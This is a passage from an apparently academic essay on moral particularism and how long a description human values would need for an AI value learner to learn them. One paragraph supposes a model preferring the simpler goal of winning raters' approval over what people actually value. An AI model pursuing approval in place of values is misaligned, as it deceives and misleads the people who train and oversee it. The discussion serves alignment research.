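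Dancy replies that even if holism is consistent with principles, it would make them "cosmic accidents", because it would be an extraordinary coincidence for reasons to behave regularly if nothing about them required it. McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, then the principle that pleasure without malice is good is no accident, even though pleasure counts toward goodness in some cases and not in others.

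If a value learner found that 1,000 varied verdicts all fitted some 50-bit rule, it would have strong evidence that the regularity was not an accident. So few rules are that short that random verdicts would fit one of them with a probability of at most 1 in 2^950. Whether people's moral verdicts fit such a short rule is an empirical question that holism does not settle.

### Uncodifiability and shapelessness

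John McDowell gives a different reason for doubting that principles are enough. He argues that however carefully someone wrote down what virtue requires, applying the rules mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. He thinks a good person knows what to do on each occasion by seeing the situation in a certain way. Generalists point out that people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules, so seeing the answer doesn't show that there are no rules behind it.

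Martha Nussbaum's account of friendship, which Graff (2024) draws on in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, offers an explanation of why rules would not cover every case. A rule has to mention features that could recur, but what we owe a friend can depend on a shared history that could not. For instance, whether to tease a friend about her driving may depend on ten years of her laughing at the same joke and on one journey after which she stopped laughing.

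This shows that a rule can't list every relevant detail in advance, but not that the details matter in unrepeatable ways. Most sentences people hear are new to them, and they understand them because the words and constructions recur. A friend's having stopped laughing also recurs, even if the journey doesn't. Nussbaum would say that this description loses something important, and perhaps it does, but the loss matters to a learner that predicts verdicts only if it changes the verdict.

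The most radical claim in this family is that moral concepts are shapeless. A tactless remark, for example, might be a joke at a funeral, a sincere compliment on someone's weight loss or a friendly question about a job the listener has just lost. Described without evaluative words, these remarks may have nothing in common that other remarks lack. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* discusses at length McDowell's idea that, however many examples of a concept we have, there may be no way to group exactly the right items together in non-evaluative terms. To see why tactless remarks belong together, one may need to understand the word "tactless" itself.

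This claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak version says that the meaning of "tactless" doesn't contain a non-evaluative pattern, though someone who knew all the correct uses of the word might still discover one. The strong version says that no such pattern exists. Väyrynen stresses that the strong version is meant to hold in principle, so showing that the pattern is too complicated for human language or thought wouldn't establish it. He finds no direct argument for it in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that it is true for all we know, and he adds that it could equally be false for all he knows. The strong version also wouldn't be unique to values, since the states we call pains or beliefs may also have nothing in common that anyone could state without psychological words.

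### The argument from learning

Three philosophers who worked in Canberra thought they could show that strong shapelessness is false. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), begin with a broken promise. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and judge it right. Then we learn that many more lives were lost as a result, and go back to our first verdict. Each change of mind follows a change in the descriptive information. From there, the argument runs as follows:

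1. People who understand the word "right" can apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
2. They learned the word from a finite number of examples.
3. They can't have learned the verdict on each new case separately, so they must have picked up something that connects the new cases with the old ones.
4. Moral words apply to acts because of what those acts are like in non-moral respects.
5. So right acts must share some pattern in their non-moral features, even if it is an enormously complicated one.

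The pattern needn't be a single property. Wittgenstein observed that games have no one feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games still share a disjunctive property, that of having this feature or that one or some other. They argue that without any pattern, we would be consistently applying one word to a disordered collection of things, which seems incredible.

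In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy replies that we may learn moral concepts from instances, but that particularists can also allow for the similarities this requires. Jay Garfield objected that a pattern people can learn with their limited minds ought to be short and clear enough to state, and nobody has stated one even for "game". Tsu (2012) develops both replies in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* to defend shapelessness. He argues that if the Canberra philosophers say we grasp the pattern without being able to put it into words, they need to explain how.

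Tsu also describes rival explanations of how we learn concepts. According to Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, people learn the properties of typical members, which other members may lack. Her subjects recognised a robin as a bird faster than they did a penguin. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that understanding "bird" involves presuming that birds fly and knowing when to drop that presumption. For McDowell, our own response to the things that fall under a concept may be what unites them. Tsu gives the example of an adult in colourful costume dancing for his aged parents. He says a Chinese observer would see filial piety, while someone from elsewhere might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not see why they are pious.

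He then questions whether consistent use requires a common nature. People use the word "jade" consistently, though it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemistry and structure and often in appearance. They could also consistently use "grue", an invented colour word for things that look green if examined up to today and blue if examined later. Whether two things count as similar also depends on the measure of similarity, which the Canberra philosophers don't supply.

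These points weaken the claim that right acts share a natural property, but they barely affect the case for compressibility. "Jadeite or nephrite" is a very short description of all jade, and the definition of "grue" fits in a sentence. A prototype plus a measure of distance from it is a compact rule for sorting birds, and so is a presumption with a list of exceptions. Tsu dismisses disjunctions like "jadeite or nephrite" as trivial, since a disjunction of all the wrong kinds of act wouldn't codify morality in any sense philosophers care about. Description length is a sharper test of triviality. A disjunction of ten features at 30 bits each that settles 1,000 one-bit verdicts compresses them to less than a third of their length, while one that lists the 1,000 cases individually saves nothing.

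McDowell's reply is harder to answer in this way. If what unites tactless remarks is how people with a certain upbringing respond to them, describing the pattern may require describing those people. The description could still be finite, but it might be far longer than anything a moral philosopher would call a principle.

Language models have since weakened Garfield's objection. They learn from a finite body of text and can apply words such as "game" and "tactless" to newly invented examples, although nobody has written down the patterns they use. So a pattern can be too long to state and still be learnable, at least by a machine. But the same evidence only partly supports the Canberra philosophers. The models learned from text full of evaluative words, in which people call one another tactless and explain why, so their success doesn't show that someone could learn the concept from neutral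 descriptions alone. What the models learned is also stored in billions of numerical weights, which are far from being a principle.

### What each claim would mean for a simplicity prior

The claim that morality doesn't reduce to principles could mean that morality has no pattern, that it has a pattern no finite set of principles can capture, or that it has a finite pattern that is too long or too foreign to put into words.

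If moral verdicts follow no pattern at all, a simplicity prior is useless. Most particularists accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. This implies that there is, at least in the abstract, a correct table of all possible cases and their verdicts. Particularists deny that such a table contains principles, since each entry would describe its case completely, down to details such as whether the act took place east of Hollywood. Without a pattern, nothing much shorter than the table would give the same verdicts. But no other way of learning from examples would work either, because verdicts on old cases would carry no information about new ones. Children couldn't learn right from wrong and adults couldn't become wiser with experience, yet particularists generally think that people do both. Tsu himself says that a lack of natural commonality is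 compatible with some order.

Richard Holton has described a position on which every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. A learner limited to finite hypotheses could then never capture the whole truth, though it might still do well. Suppose each new principle takes 30 bits to state and settles half of the cases that the earlier ones left open, and that recording the verdict in an open case takes one bit. With 1,000 verdicts, the shortest two-part code contains five principles and leaves about 3 per cent of cases open. With a million verdicts, it contains fifteen and leaves about 3 in 100,000 open.

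The halving is an optimistic assumption, but part of the result doesn't depend on it. If every case falls under some principle on an endless numbered list, and new cases keep coming from the same source, some finite stretch of the list covers 99 per cent of them. That stretch might be impossibly long, and the remaining 1 per cent might include the cases that matter most. Holton's view therefore counts against a prior strong enough to stop the learner adding principles as evidence accumulates, and against any list its designers treat as closed. It is compatible with an ordinary simplicity prior, which lets the hypothesis grow with the data.

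The philosopher Selim Berker raises a problem for particularists who say that no finite rule describes how reasons combine into a verdict. They usually explain a reason as something that counts in favour of an act. Berker argues that without some account of how reasons add up or otherwise combine, it is hard to say what "counting in favour" means. Particularists could accept such an account, but he thinks this would commit them to many exceptionless principles.

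If the pattern is finite but too long or too foreign to put into words, morality could not be written down as a short list, and a constitution, a written list of principles used to train or judge a model, could not settle every case. But a simplicity prior depends only on the pattern's length in the learner's own language. A pattern might be short in terms of the features a neural network has learned and still have no English translation.

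Shapelessness matters to a value learner mainly because it affects which vocabulary simplicity should be measured in. Suppose a learner needs 300 bits to spell out "tactless" in neutral terms. At an expected error rate of 10 per cent, it needs about 95 corrected verdicts before it adopts a rule against tactless remarks. If its language already contains the word and the rule takes 10 bits, it needs four. If strong shapelessness is true, no finite description in neutral terms is exactly right, so the learner with the neutral vocabulary can only approximate the concept. McDowell's view therefore gives a designer good reason not to measure simplicity in terms of pixels or bodily movements, but no reason to avoid measuring it in terms of concepts that people already have.

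### A network trained on 59 cases

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Guarini's *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) tested this idea on a small network. Each case involved two people, Jack and Jill, and an act of either killing or allowing to die, along with motives and consequences drawn from fourteen phrases. The network received a case one phrase at a time, stored its intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and then classified the act as permissible or impermissible. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Training worked far better when the network had to give a verdict on each partial description as well as on the whole case.

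Some of the cases came from the debate about abortion. In a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die as permissible if it frees a person from an imposed burden like this, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. The training set included four cases of each type. The network applied this distinction correctly in all 66 new test cases, 33 of each type.

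Guarini then tested the network on the bare case "Jack kills Jill", which was not in its training data, and the network classified it as impermissible. When he replaced the act with a meaningless filler and kept the freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. It classified killing to escape a burden as impermissible, but its internal representation of one such case was closer, by a statistical measure of distance, to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. His explanation is that killing counted against the act and freedom counted for it throughout, but the network's final layer gave killing more weight than the earlier layer had. He takes this as evidence against the extreme form of holism, which holds that features have no tendency to count for or against an act outside a particular context. He argues that a learner with no such tendencies to carry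 over would have to store every case separately and could not generalize.

Dancy's own holism is more moderate because it allows a feature to have a default direction that context can reverse or cancel. For a learner, this default amounts to a prior expectation about how the feature will count. Guarini thinks that context cancels defaults less often than Dancy's view might suggest. Suppose a man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people trapped behind him can get out only by killing him. This case seems morally closer to one in which they must gravely wound him than to one in which they only have to ask him to push harder. That would be hard to explain if saving the group reduced the weight of killing to zero.

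The experiment can't settle the dispute about codifiability, because Guarini built each case from a short list of repeatable phrases that he already knew to be relevant. The cases couldn't include anything like a shared history with a friend. Guarini also acknowledges that a different measure of distance might have given different similarities between cases.

It does illustrate that the number of weights is a poor guide to complexity. If every memory unit feeds every internal unit, as is usual in networks of this design, Guarini's network has 792 connection weights. Even at one bit each, they would take more than 13 times as many bits to write down as the 59 verdicts on complete cases. Under a naive two-part code, listing the verdicts would therefore have been shorter than encoding the network, yet the network generalized.

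Later language models are a better test of Dancy's suggestion because they learn from ordinary text which features to represent. This avoids the objection that a human had already picked out the relevant ones. But these models are so much larger that finding out how one feature contributes to a verdict, which Guarini could do with a few substitutions and a plot, is now itself a research problem.

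### Learning without a human form of life

Graff thinks that a machine with fixed rules will miss features its designers didn't foresee. He imagines a healthcare robot deciding whether to tell a patient's family that the patient has refused his medicine. The answer depends on the patient's state of mind and his relationship with his family, which could take countless forms. A neural network can extract such features from raw data without anyone listing them. But Graff thinks learning from examples has another problem, because any finite set of examples is consistent with indefinitely many ways of judging new cases, and further rules for interpreting the examples would themselves need interpreting.

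People nevertheless judge new cases in much the same way. Following Wittgenstein, Graff attributes this to a shared form of life: common biology and upbringing, and agreement about such things as what is similar to what and what counts as a rebuke or an apology. A child who hurts someone with a joke is told that it was wrong, but she also hears a tone of voice, and someone asks how she would feel in the other person's place. Graff argues that a network gets only the labels, without the background that would give them their point. He compares the danger to adversarial examples in image recognition, in which a change too small for people to notice makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

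Graff accepts that a machine could in principle learn to do the right thing often enough, but he argues that we would have no good grounds for believing that it had, because we can't infer from its success on past cases how it will treat new ones. When we judge people, we also look at the reasons they give and how they take correction. He therefore thinks such machines may be feasible only in restricted areas of public morality, where this kind of sensitivity matters less.

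The "no free lunch" theorems rest on the same point about finite examples, and every learner, human or not, handles it by using some prior. Graff adds that humans share a prior. A machine with a generic preference for simplicity might find a different continuation simplest and follow it just as consistently. This is a good argument against assuming that any simplicity prior will do, and it suggests giving the learner a prior closer to the human one.

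Some machine errors are of the opposite kind, though. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* describes a test of Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021 to give moral verdicts. The psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked it about killing one person to save others. Delphi rejected the killing to save one person, approved it to save 100, and rejected it again to save 101. A rule that treats 101 differently from 100 takes more bits than a rule with a single threshold, so a stronger preference for simplicity would have helped.

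Graff conceded in 2024 that large language models had learned to produce language rather well, and that this too seems to be a skill nobody can codify. He thought moral decisions were harder because their relevant inputs include sights, sounds and shared memories, which are hard to put into a training example. Current models accept images and sound, and many can keep notes on past conversations, so this obstacle is smaller than it was. Their training text also contains much of the form of life he describes, including rebukes, apologies and arguments about whether a joke went too far. People can now also correct a model in words, with reasons and comparisons, instead of only adding labelled cases.

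His worry about evidence has held up better. When a friend says "I see your point" after hurting someone with a joke, we expect her to behave differently next time, partly because we know what it usually takes for a person to say that and mean it. A language model has learned from many examples what people say when they accept a correction, so it can produce the same words whether or not its behaviour later changes.

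## How long a description human values would need

Human values could follow a regular pattern and still take an enormous amount of information to write down. In *Complexity of value*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has to do the right thing without observing humans any further once its programmers finish writing it. He claims that its preferences would have to contain a large amount of information, and that an AI whose goal fit in a little data or code would not act acceptably.

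The claim covers only goals that someone writes out directly. A value learner is meant to find out what people value and then pursue it, and such a program might be much shorter than a description of the values it learns. So the thesis is mainly an argument for learning values instead of writing them by hand.

It also covers only programs that people could run and would be willing to run. Yudkowsky considers a very simple machine, with perhaps 100 states, that replays evolution until it produces a species much like ours and then reads off that species' values. If such a machine is possible, human values have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity. But running the machine would take an unrealistic amount of computing power, and it would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. The relevant length for a value learner is therefore that of the shortest description it can actually use.

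### Reasons to expect a long description

Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these seem to be means to others. For example, a little more freedom usually makes people happier, so a machine whose only goal was happiness might promote freedom if it had little power. With a great deal of power, it would have better ways to pursue that goal, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness. A short principle can therefore fit most everyday judgments and still leave out much of what people care about.

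Single items on the list may also need long descriptions. Yudkowsky imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Each time he rejects a proposal, he adds information that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier rejections. A human listener would need far fewer corrections, though, because she already knows what people are like.

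He contrasts this with learning facts, where a learner can work out a lot from two rules, "prefer simpler hypotheses" and "prefer hypotheses that match the evidence". Natural selection shaped humans to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out how planets move. If no similarly small set of rules underlies values, an AI that does well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth.

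Yudkowsky's general argument against short formulas is weaker. It relies on the fact that hardly any strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened to 990 bytes. He puts the share at under 1 in 1,024, but the true figure is under 1 in 10²³. That fact is about strings picked at random, though, and human values came from evolution, upbringing and argument, which may well have left patterns like those Goldblum and colleagues found in other real data. The argument is a good reason to distrust a neat formula that nobody has checked against cases, but it doesn't show that no short formula exists.

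A long description need not be hard to learn. Suppose it takes 1,000 bytes, the figure Yudkowsky uses as an illustration. That is 8,000 bits, and a yes-or-no verdict supplies at most one bit, so a learner with no relevant knowledge needs at least 8,000 verdicts. If a tenth of the verdicts are random errors, it needs at least 15,000. Machine learning systems often use far more data than that. Yudkowsky worries that the data may never cover some of the distinctions that matter. If 50 bytes stay undetermined, 2⁴⁰⁰ descriptions of human values still fit the data, and the learner's prior determines which one it adopts. He thinks an error of this size could destroy most of the value of the outcome, depending on how hard the system optimizes.

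### Long but finite

In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky makes the point with a story that sounds like an argument for particularism. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a device that makes any outcome you specify more likely. You ask for her to be far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Every clause you add leaves another way for the wish to go wrong, which recalls McDowell's doubts that virtue can be written down as rules.

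Unlike McDowell, Yudkowsky concludes that because a brain is finite, some finite message would describe every judgement a person would make, though the message may not be short. If those judgements follow a pattern, a learner with enough data can learn it even if describing it takes a million bits.

The story doesn't show how long the message is. Yudkowsky compares the added clauses to programming arithmetic one sum at a time (fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one). The rule for addition is short even though the list of sums never ends. An endless series of patches suggests that someone is listing cases instead of stating the rule behind them, and that rule could be any length.

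### What the genome limits

One reason to expect a moderate length is that people start life with limited information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or about 6 billion bits at two bits each, and much of that has nothing to do with values. A commenter on the recorded lecture *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* summarises a stronger version of the argument, in which the genome's small size implies that whatever generates human values and can't be learned from the environment is no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector. The commenter asks whether this contradicts the complexity of value.

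If human values depended on a hundred detectors, and each took 10,000 bits to describe (a figure chosen only for illustration), describing them all would take a million bits, or about 20,000 words of plain text. That is longer than any principle a moral philosopher has proposed, but very small compared with a modern neural network.

The argument also leaves out what people learn after birth. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, points out that a mind's values depend on its experience as well as on its built-in rewards. In terms of description length,

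L(values) ≤ L(innate start) + L(experience) + a constant

where the constant covers the rules by which a brain develops. The genome limits only the innate part. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay that calls itself speculative, suggests that the innate part is a minor one. It describes human values as mostly verbal concepts that people learn from experience, which low-level rewards then help to connect to behaviour.

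A lifetime of experience contains a vast number of bits, but most of them can't matter much to a person's values, because people whose childhoods differed in nearly every detail still agree that cruelty is bad and friendship is good. The commenter who raised the point about experience doesn't think human values are particularly simple, but says they aren't large enough to use up the brain's spare capacity.

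*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* argues for a different limit, that people by default care only about things they could, in principle, easily influence or comprehend. The reason it gives is that anything harder to influence or comprehend couldn't have mattered to people in the past, and new values grow out of old ones. For example, people care about diamonds and how they look, but not about quantum entanglement between a diamond's atoms and atoms elsewhere. Similarly, someone playing *Super Mario Bros.* cares where Mario is, but not what the game's random number generator is currently producing.

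This would limit the complexity of each thing people care about, but not how many such things there are or how they trade off. Thirty comprehensible goods form 435 pairs, and each pair might need its own exchange rate. The goods are also comprehensible only relative to human senses and hands. Even a diamond would be hard to specify for a learner that described the world atom by atom. The essay proposes to address this by ranking variables by properties such as slow, smooth and continuous change. That amounts to choosing the language in which the learner measures simplicity, and if the principle is right, human values would be much shorter to state in that language.

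### Telling someone who already knows

How many bits a message needs depends on what its receiver already has. The conditional description length L(V | W) is the number of bits needed to state V to a receiver that already has W. Stating both from nothing is always enough, so

L(V) ≤ L(W) + L(V | W) + a constant

L(V) can therefore be enormous while L(V | W) is small, if most of the information in V is also in W. For example, a footnote in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) suggests that people may really be trying to maximise their personal happiness when they drive. "Personal happiness" is only two words in English, but an engineer has to define it in terms of positions, speeds and other states of the world.

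Language models make it possible to estimate conditional lengths. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, and estimates it for programs with access to a model. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. Programs of a few kilobytes could get strong performance from models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At many points in training, though, strong performance required programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Later training reduced the length to less than a kilobyte.

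None of these tasks was moral judgement, so the lengths don't directly apply to values. But promises, cruelty and friendship come up in a language model's training text at least as often as algebra, so it would be surprising if values needed a far longer program than mathematics did. The complexity-of-value thesis could still be true, because it is about L(V), for an AI that gets no more information from people, and a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of that information.

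### Knowing values and acting on them

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) observes that GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and can do so in words that anyone can read and use. He argues that programmers are therefore close to having an explicit function that scores outcomes much as people do, and that this should change people's minds about how hard alignment is. He had in mind Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long treated the complexity of values as a main source of difficulty. A commenter summarized the argument as code that would, in effect, "call GPT and ask it what's good", and Barnett accepted the summary.

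One reply was that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short a description, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others answered that a stranger on the phone lacks context and thinks more slowly than the machine asking for advice, whereas a language model could be part of that machine. That difference is real, but a short pointer also inherits every mistake in whatever it points to, and these mistakes may only show up in cases unlike any that people have tested.

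Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting something so complicated into a machine's preferences rather than its predictions. In 2024 he added a note to the essay about wishes saying that this had been its point. Barnett agrees that getting a machine to care about values is a further problem. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own, and what evidence would count either way. Nobody in the thread settled that, and a model's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence, since a system that only predicts approval would give the same ones.

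A further comment is about conditional length, which is how long a goal's description is given everything the model knows about the world. The question is then which of the goals that do well in training has the shortest description. If "what people value" takes 20 bits in the model's own terms and "what the raters will approve of" takes 15, a simplicity prior favours the second by 32 to 1. If the raters' verdicts are the only data, the second goal also fits them at least as well, so more of the same data will not correct the choice. The model's knowledge of the human world shortens the description of many wrong goals as well as the right one.

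### Counting demonstrations

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* tries to show that complex values would be practically impossible to learn. It suggests that evolution passed human motivation through a few narrow channels, and that such lossy compression would produce the inconsistencies people show. Its evidence is a calculation that uses Abbeel and Ng's theorem about a learner that watches an expert.

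The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k features, such as whether a car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The learner already knows the features and lacks only the weights, whose absolute sizes add up to at most 1. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step, which gives a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. To come within ε of the expert's total reward with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

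m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives these numbers:

| Discount factor | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (about 10 steps) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 (about 100 steps) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that complex values would need "at least 20 billion samples" and that we would be doomed. But Abbeel and Ng proved only that this many demonstrations are enough, not that they are necessary. With one feature for each of the 360 million parameters in the Google Maps model mentioned earlier, their bound gives about 170 trillion demonstrations even at the shorter horizon, yet that model needed only 110 million trips. The comparison is rough because that project measured success differently, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a million to one.

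The post also treats ε = 0.1 as a 10 per cent tolerance, but in the theorem ε is an amount of total reward. Total reward can reach 10 at the shorter horizon and 100 at the longer one, so ε = 0.1 requires the learner to come within 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the maximum, respectively. With a tolerance of 10 per cent of the maximum, the learner would need about 2.1 million demonstrations for 1,000 features at either horizon.

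A later result removes most of the difference between simple and complex values. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), proved a similar guarantee for a new algorithm, in which the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of k. Since the weights add up to at most 1, the error in the total reward can't exceed the worst error in any one feature. Every demonstration also gives information about all the features at once. If other sources of error are negligible, their theorem needs

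m ≥ [18 / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ)

At the longer horizon, with the post's other settings, this gives 108 million demonstrations for 10 features and 191 million for 1,000. The larger number of features therefore needs less than twice as many demonstrations, instead of about 177 times as many. With a tolerance of 10 per cent of the maximum, 1,000 features need about 19,000 demonstrations. Syed and Schapire believed that this part of their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so the post's large gap is probably due more to a loose proof than to any real difficulty in learning complex values.

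Both theorems also guarantee less than a value learner needs. They show that the learner will do about as well as the expert in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. As Abbeel and Ng say, the learner may never recover the expert's actual reward function, so it could still go badly wrong in a new environment.

### Few dimensions and short descriptions

A more basic objection from the post's commenters is that the number of dimensions is different from the length of a description. Researchers have found that a few directions in a language model's internal activity can control how well or badly it behaves across many topics. One commenter replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant". Nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. The number is useful only to someone who already has the concept, and a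 direction for goodness likewise relies on everything else the model has learned.

The formula for demonstrations also leaves out the length of the features, because k counts only the weights. At 16 bits per weight, the full description of a reward function takes 16k bits plus the length of all the features. A reward with 1,000 features that take 10 bits each to define needs 26,000 bits, including the weights. A reward with a single feature that takes a million bits to define needs far more. The post's author conceded that each dimension could have a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one.

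Another commenter proposed an upper limit on that length. Some models with 8 billion weights represent goodness reasonably well, and at one byte per weight they fit in 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits. This limit is about ten times the size of the genome, and it is very loose because the weights also encode everything else the models learned. The commenter suggested getting a better estimate by measuring what fraction of the weights deals with goodness.

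The number of dimensions still matters once a learner has the features. The post predicts that if values have about ten dimensions, a learner's predictions of people's choices should improve little after about 150 comparisons. We would learn little about L(V) from such a result, but it would be useful to anyone building a value learner on top of a language model, because such a learner starts with most of the concepts and mainly has to learn how people weigh them.

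## The middle view of simple principles with learned exceptions

A learner that already has concepts such as promises, injury and kindness could start with a few general principles about them and learn the exceptions from people's verdicts on particular cases. This is a middle position between a strong simplicity prior and the view that principles are not enough. In the example with 1,000 verdicts, the two-part code selected a hypothesis of this kind, a short rule about promises with one exception. Anyone who holds this position has to explain what a principle with unlisted exceptions means, and how a decision about one case should affect the next.

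### Principles that allow for exceptions

Philosophers call a principle hedged if it allows for exceptions without listing them, as in "lying is wrong, other things being equal". A hedge can easily make a principle trivial. Väyrynen notes that if the hedge only means "except when it isn't wrong", the principle can't explain why any lie is wrong. A learner couldn't use it to predict anything either.

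In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), a symposium by Cullity and Holton, Richard Holton gives the hedge a definite meaning. He starts from the puzzle that adding a premise can never make a valid argument invalid, yet moral arguments seem to fail when we learn more. "This is a killing, and you shouldn't kill" seems to settle the matter until we hear that the killing was in self-defence. Holton's solution is to add the premise "That's it" to the argument and the same clause to the principle, which becomes "If an act is a killing and that's it, you shouldn't do it." "That's it" means that no other true principle, together with the facts of the case, supersedes the ones in the argument. A principle supersedes another if its conditions are stricter and its verdict is incompatible. The principle that you may kill in self-defence supersedes the general one only when the killing really is in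 self-defence, so exceptions that don't apply to the case are irrelevant.

The "that's it" clause creates a problem, which Holton credits to Tim Williamson. To refute the absurd principle "if an act is a killing and that's it, you should do it", we need a wrongful killing in which nothing supersedes the principle. But any such killing also falls under a more specific principle, "if an act is a killing and grass is green and that's it, you shouldn't do it". Because grass is green, this principle always supersedes the absurd one, so no case can refute it. Holton replies that a sentence with an idle clause like this isn't a moral principle, although he admits that he hasn't worked out the details. The two-part code already penalizes idle clauses, because "and grass is green" makes a rule longer without correcting any verdict. So even Holton, who thinks no finite set of principles captures morality,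 needs a modest preference for simplicity.

Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, objects that the "that's it" clause is viciously circular. Holton concedes that he defines "that's it" in terms of superseding and superseding partly in terms of "that's it", but he thinks the circle is harmless. It is harmless at least for a learner with a finite list of principles, because the learner can begin with the strictest principles that apply, which nothing on the list supersedes, and work down to the more general ones.

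Mark Lance and Margaret Little hedge principles differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their account, lying is wrong under privileged or normal conditions. Conditions may be abnormal because a murderer at the door wants to know where your friend is, or because you are playing a game in which bluffing is part of the fun. In the game, the principle about lying loses its point rather than being outweighed by another principle. Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to generics, general statements that tolerate exceptions to very different degrees. "Mosquitoes have wings" has few exceptions, while "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" has many. If Thakral is right, a learner shouldn't assume the same rate of exceptions for every principle.

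Cullity's half of the symposium suggests how a short list of norms could generate its own exceptions. He treats considerations such as enjoyment as presumptive reasons, which count in favour of an act unless a conflict with another norm on the list undermines them. Malicious enjoyment gives no good reason to act because malice conflicts with the norm against harming people, and the enjoyment of domination gives none because it conflicts with the norm against coercion. Exceptions like these add very little to the length of a hypothesis, because one general clause would cover all of the up to 90 ways in which ten norms could undermine one another.

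Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge think moral knowledge requires more than hedges. They argue that recognising a particular act as wrong presupposes default principles, each of which names a feature that gives a reason, other things being equal. A practically wise person, who can judge any new kind of case, would also need exceptionless principles that cover all the possible defeaters. The number of defeaters must be finite, because nobody could check an endless list. Critics reply that real practical wisdom may fail in utterly novel cases, and Väyrynen adds that it is unclear why the limits of human knowledge should limit the complexity of moral facts. His point has most force if the learner's target is moral truth, since people's actual judgements do depend on what limited minds can keep track of. A learner that can ask someone about unfamiliar cases can also manage with default principles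 alone.

### Turning decided cases into priorities

John Horty has turned defaults of this sort into a formal system, which *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) applies to artificial agents. A default rule has the form X → Y, for example "if you promised, keep the promise". The rule is triggered when its premise holds, and another triggered rule defeats it if that rule has higher priority and an incompatible conclusion. An exception is therefore a higher-ranked rule. A machine that reasons this way needs a source for the rankings, and Horty's theory of legal precedent gets them from decided cases.

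*Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) sets out the theory. A case consists of factors, each of which favours one of two sides. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. The decision-maker picks a side and gives a reason for it that holds in the case. The decision ranks that reason, and any larger set of factors that includes it, above every opposing reason present in the case. Later decisions must not reverse a ranking.

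Suppose you have promised to drive a friend to the airport. The first two cases below have been decided and the third is new.

| Case | For driving the friend | Against | Decision and reason | Priority added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She relies on the lift | You are tired | Drive her, because she relies on it | Reliance above tiredness |
| 2 | She relies on the lift | A neighbour with a broken arm needs a driver | Take the neighbour, because of the injury | Injury above reliance |
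| 3 | She relies on the lift, and her father is dying | A neighbour with a broken arm needs a driver | Open | – |

Cases 1 and 2 settle some new combinations. Suppose the friend relies on the lift, the neighbour is injured and you are tired. The only reason for driving the friend is that she relies on you. Driving her for that reason would rank reliance above injury, which case 2 rules out, so you must take the neighbour.

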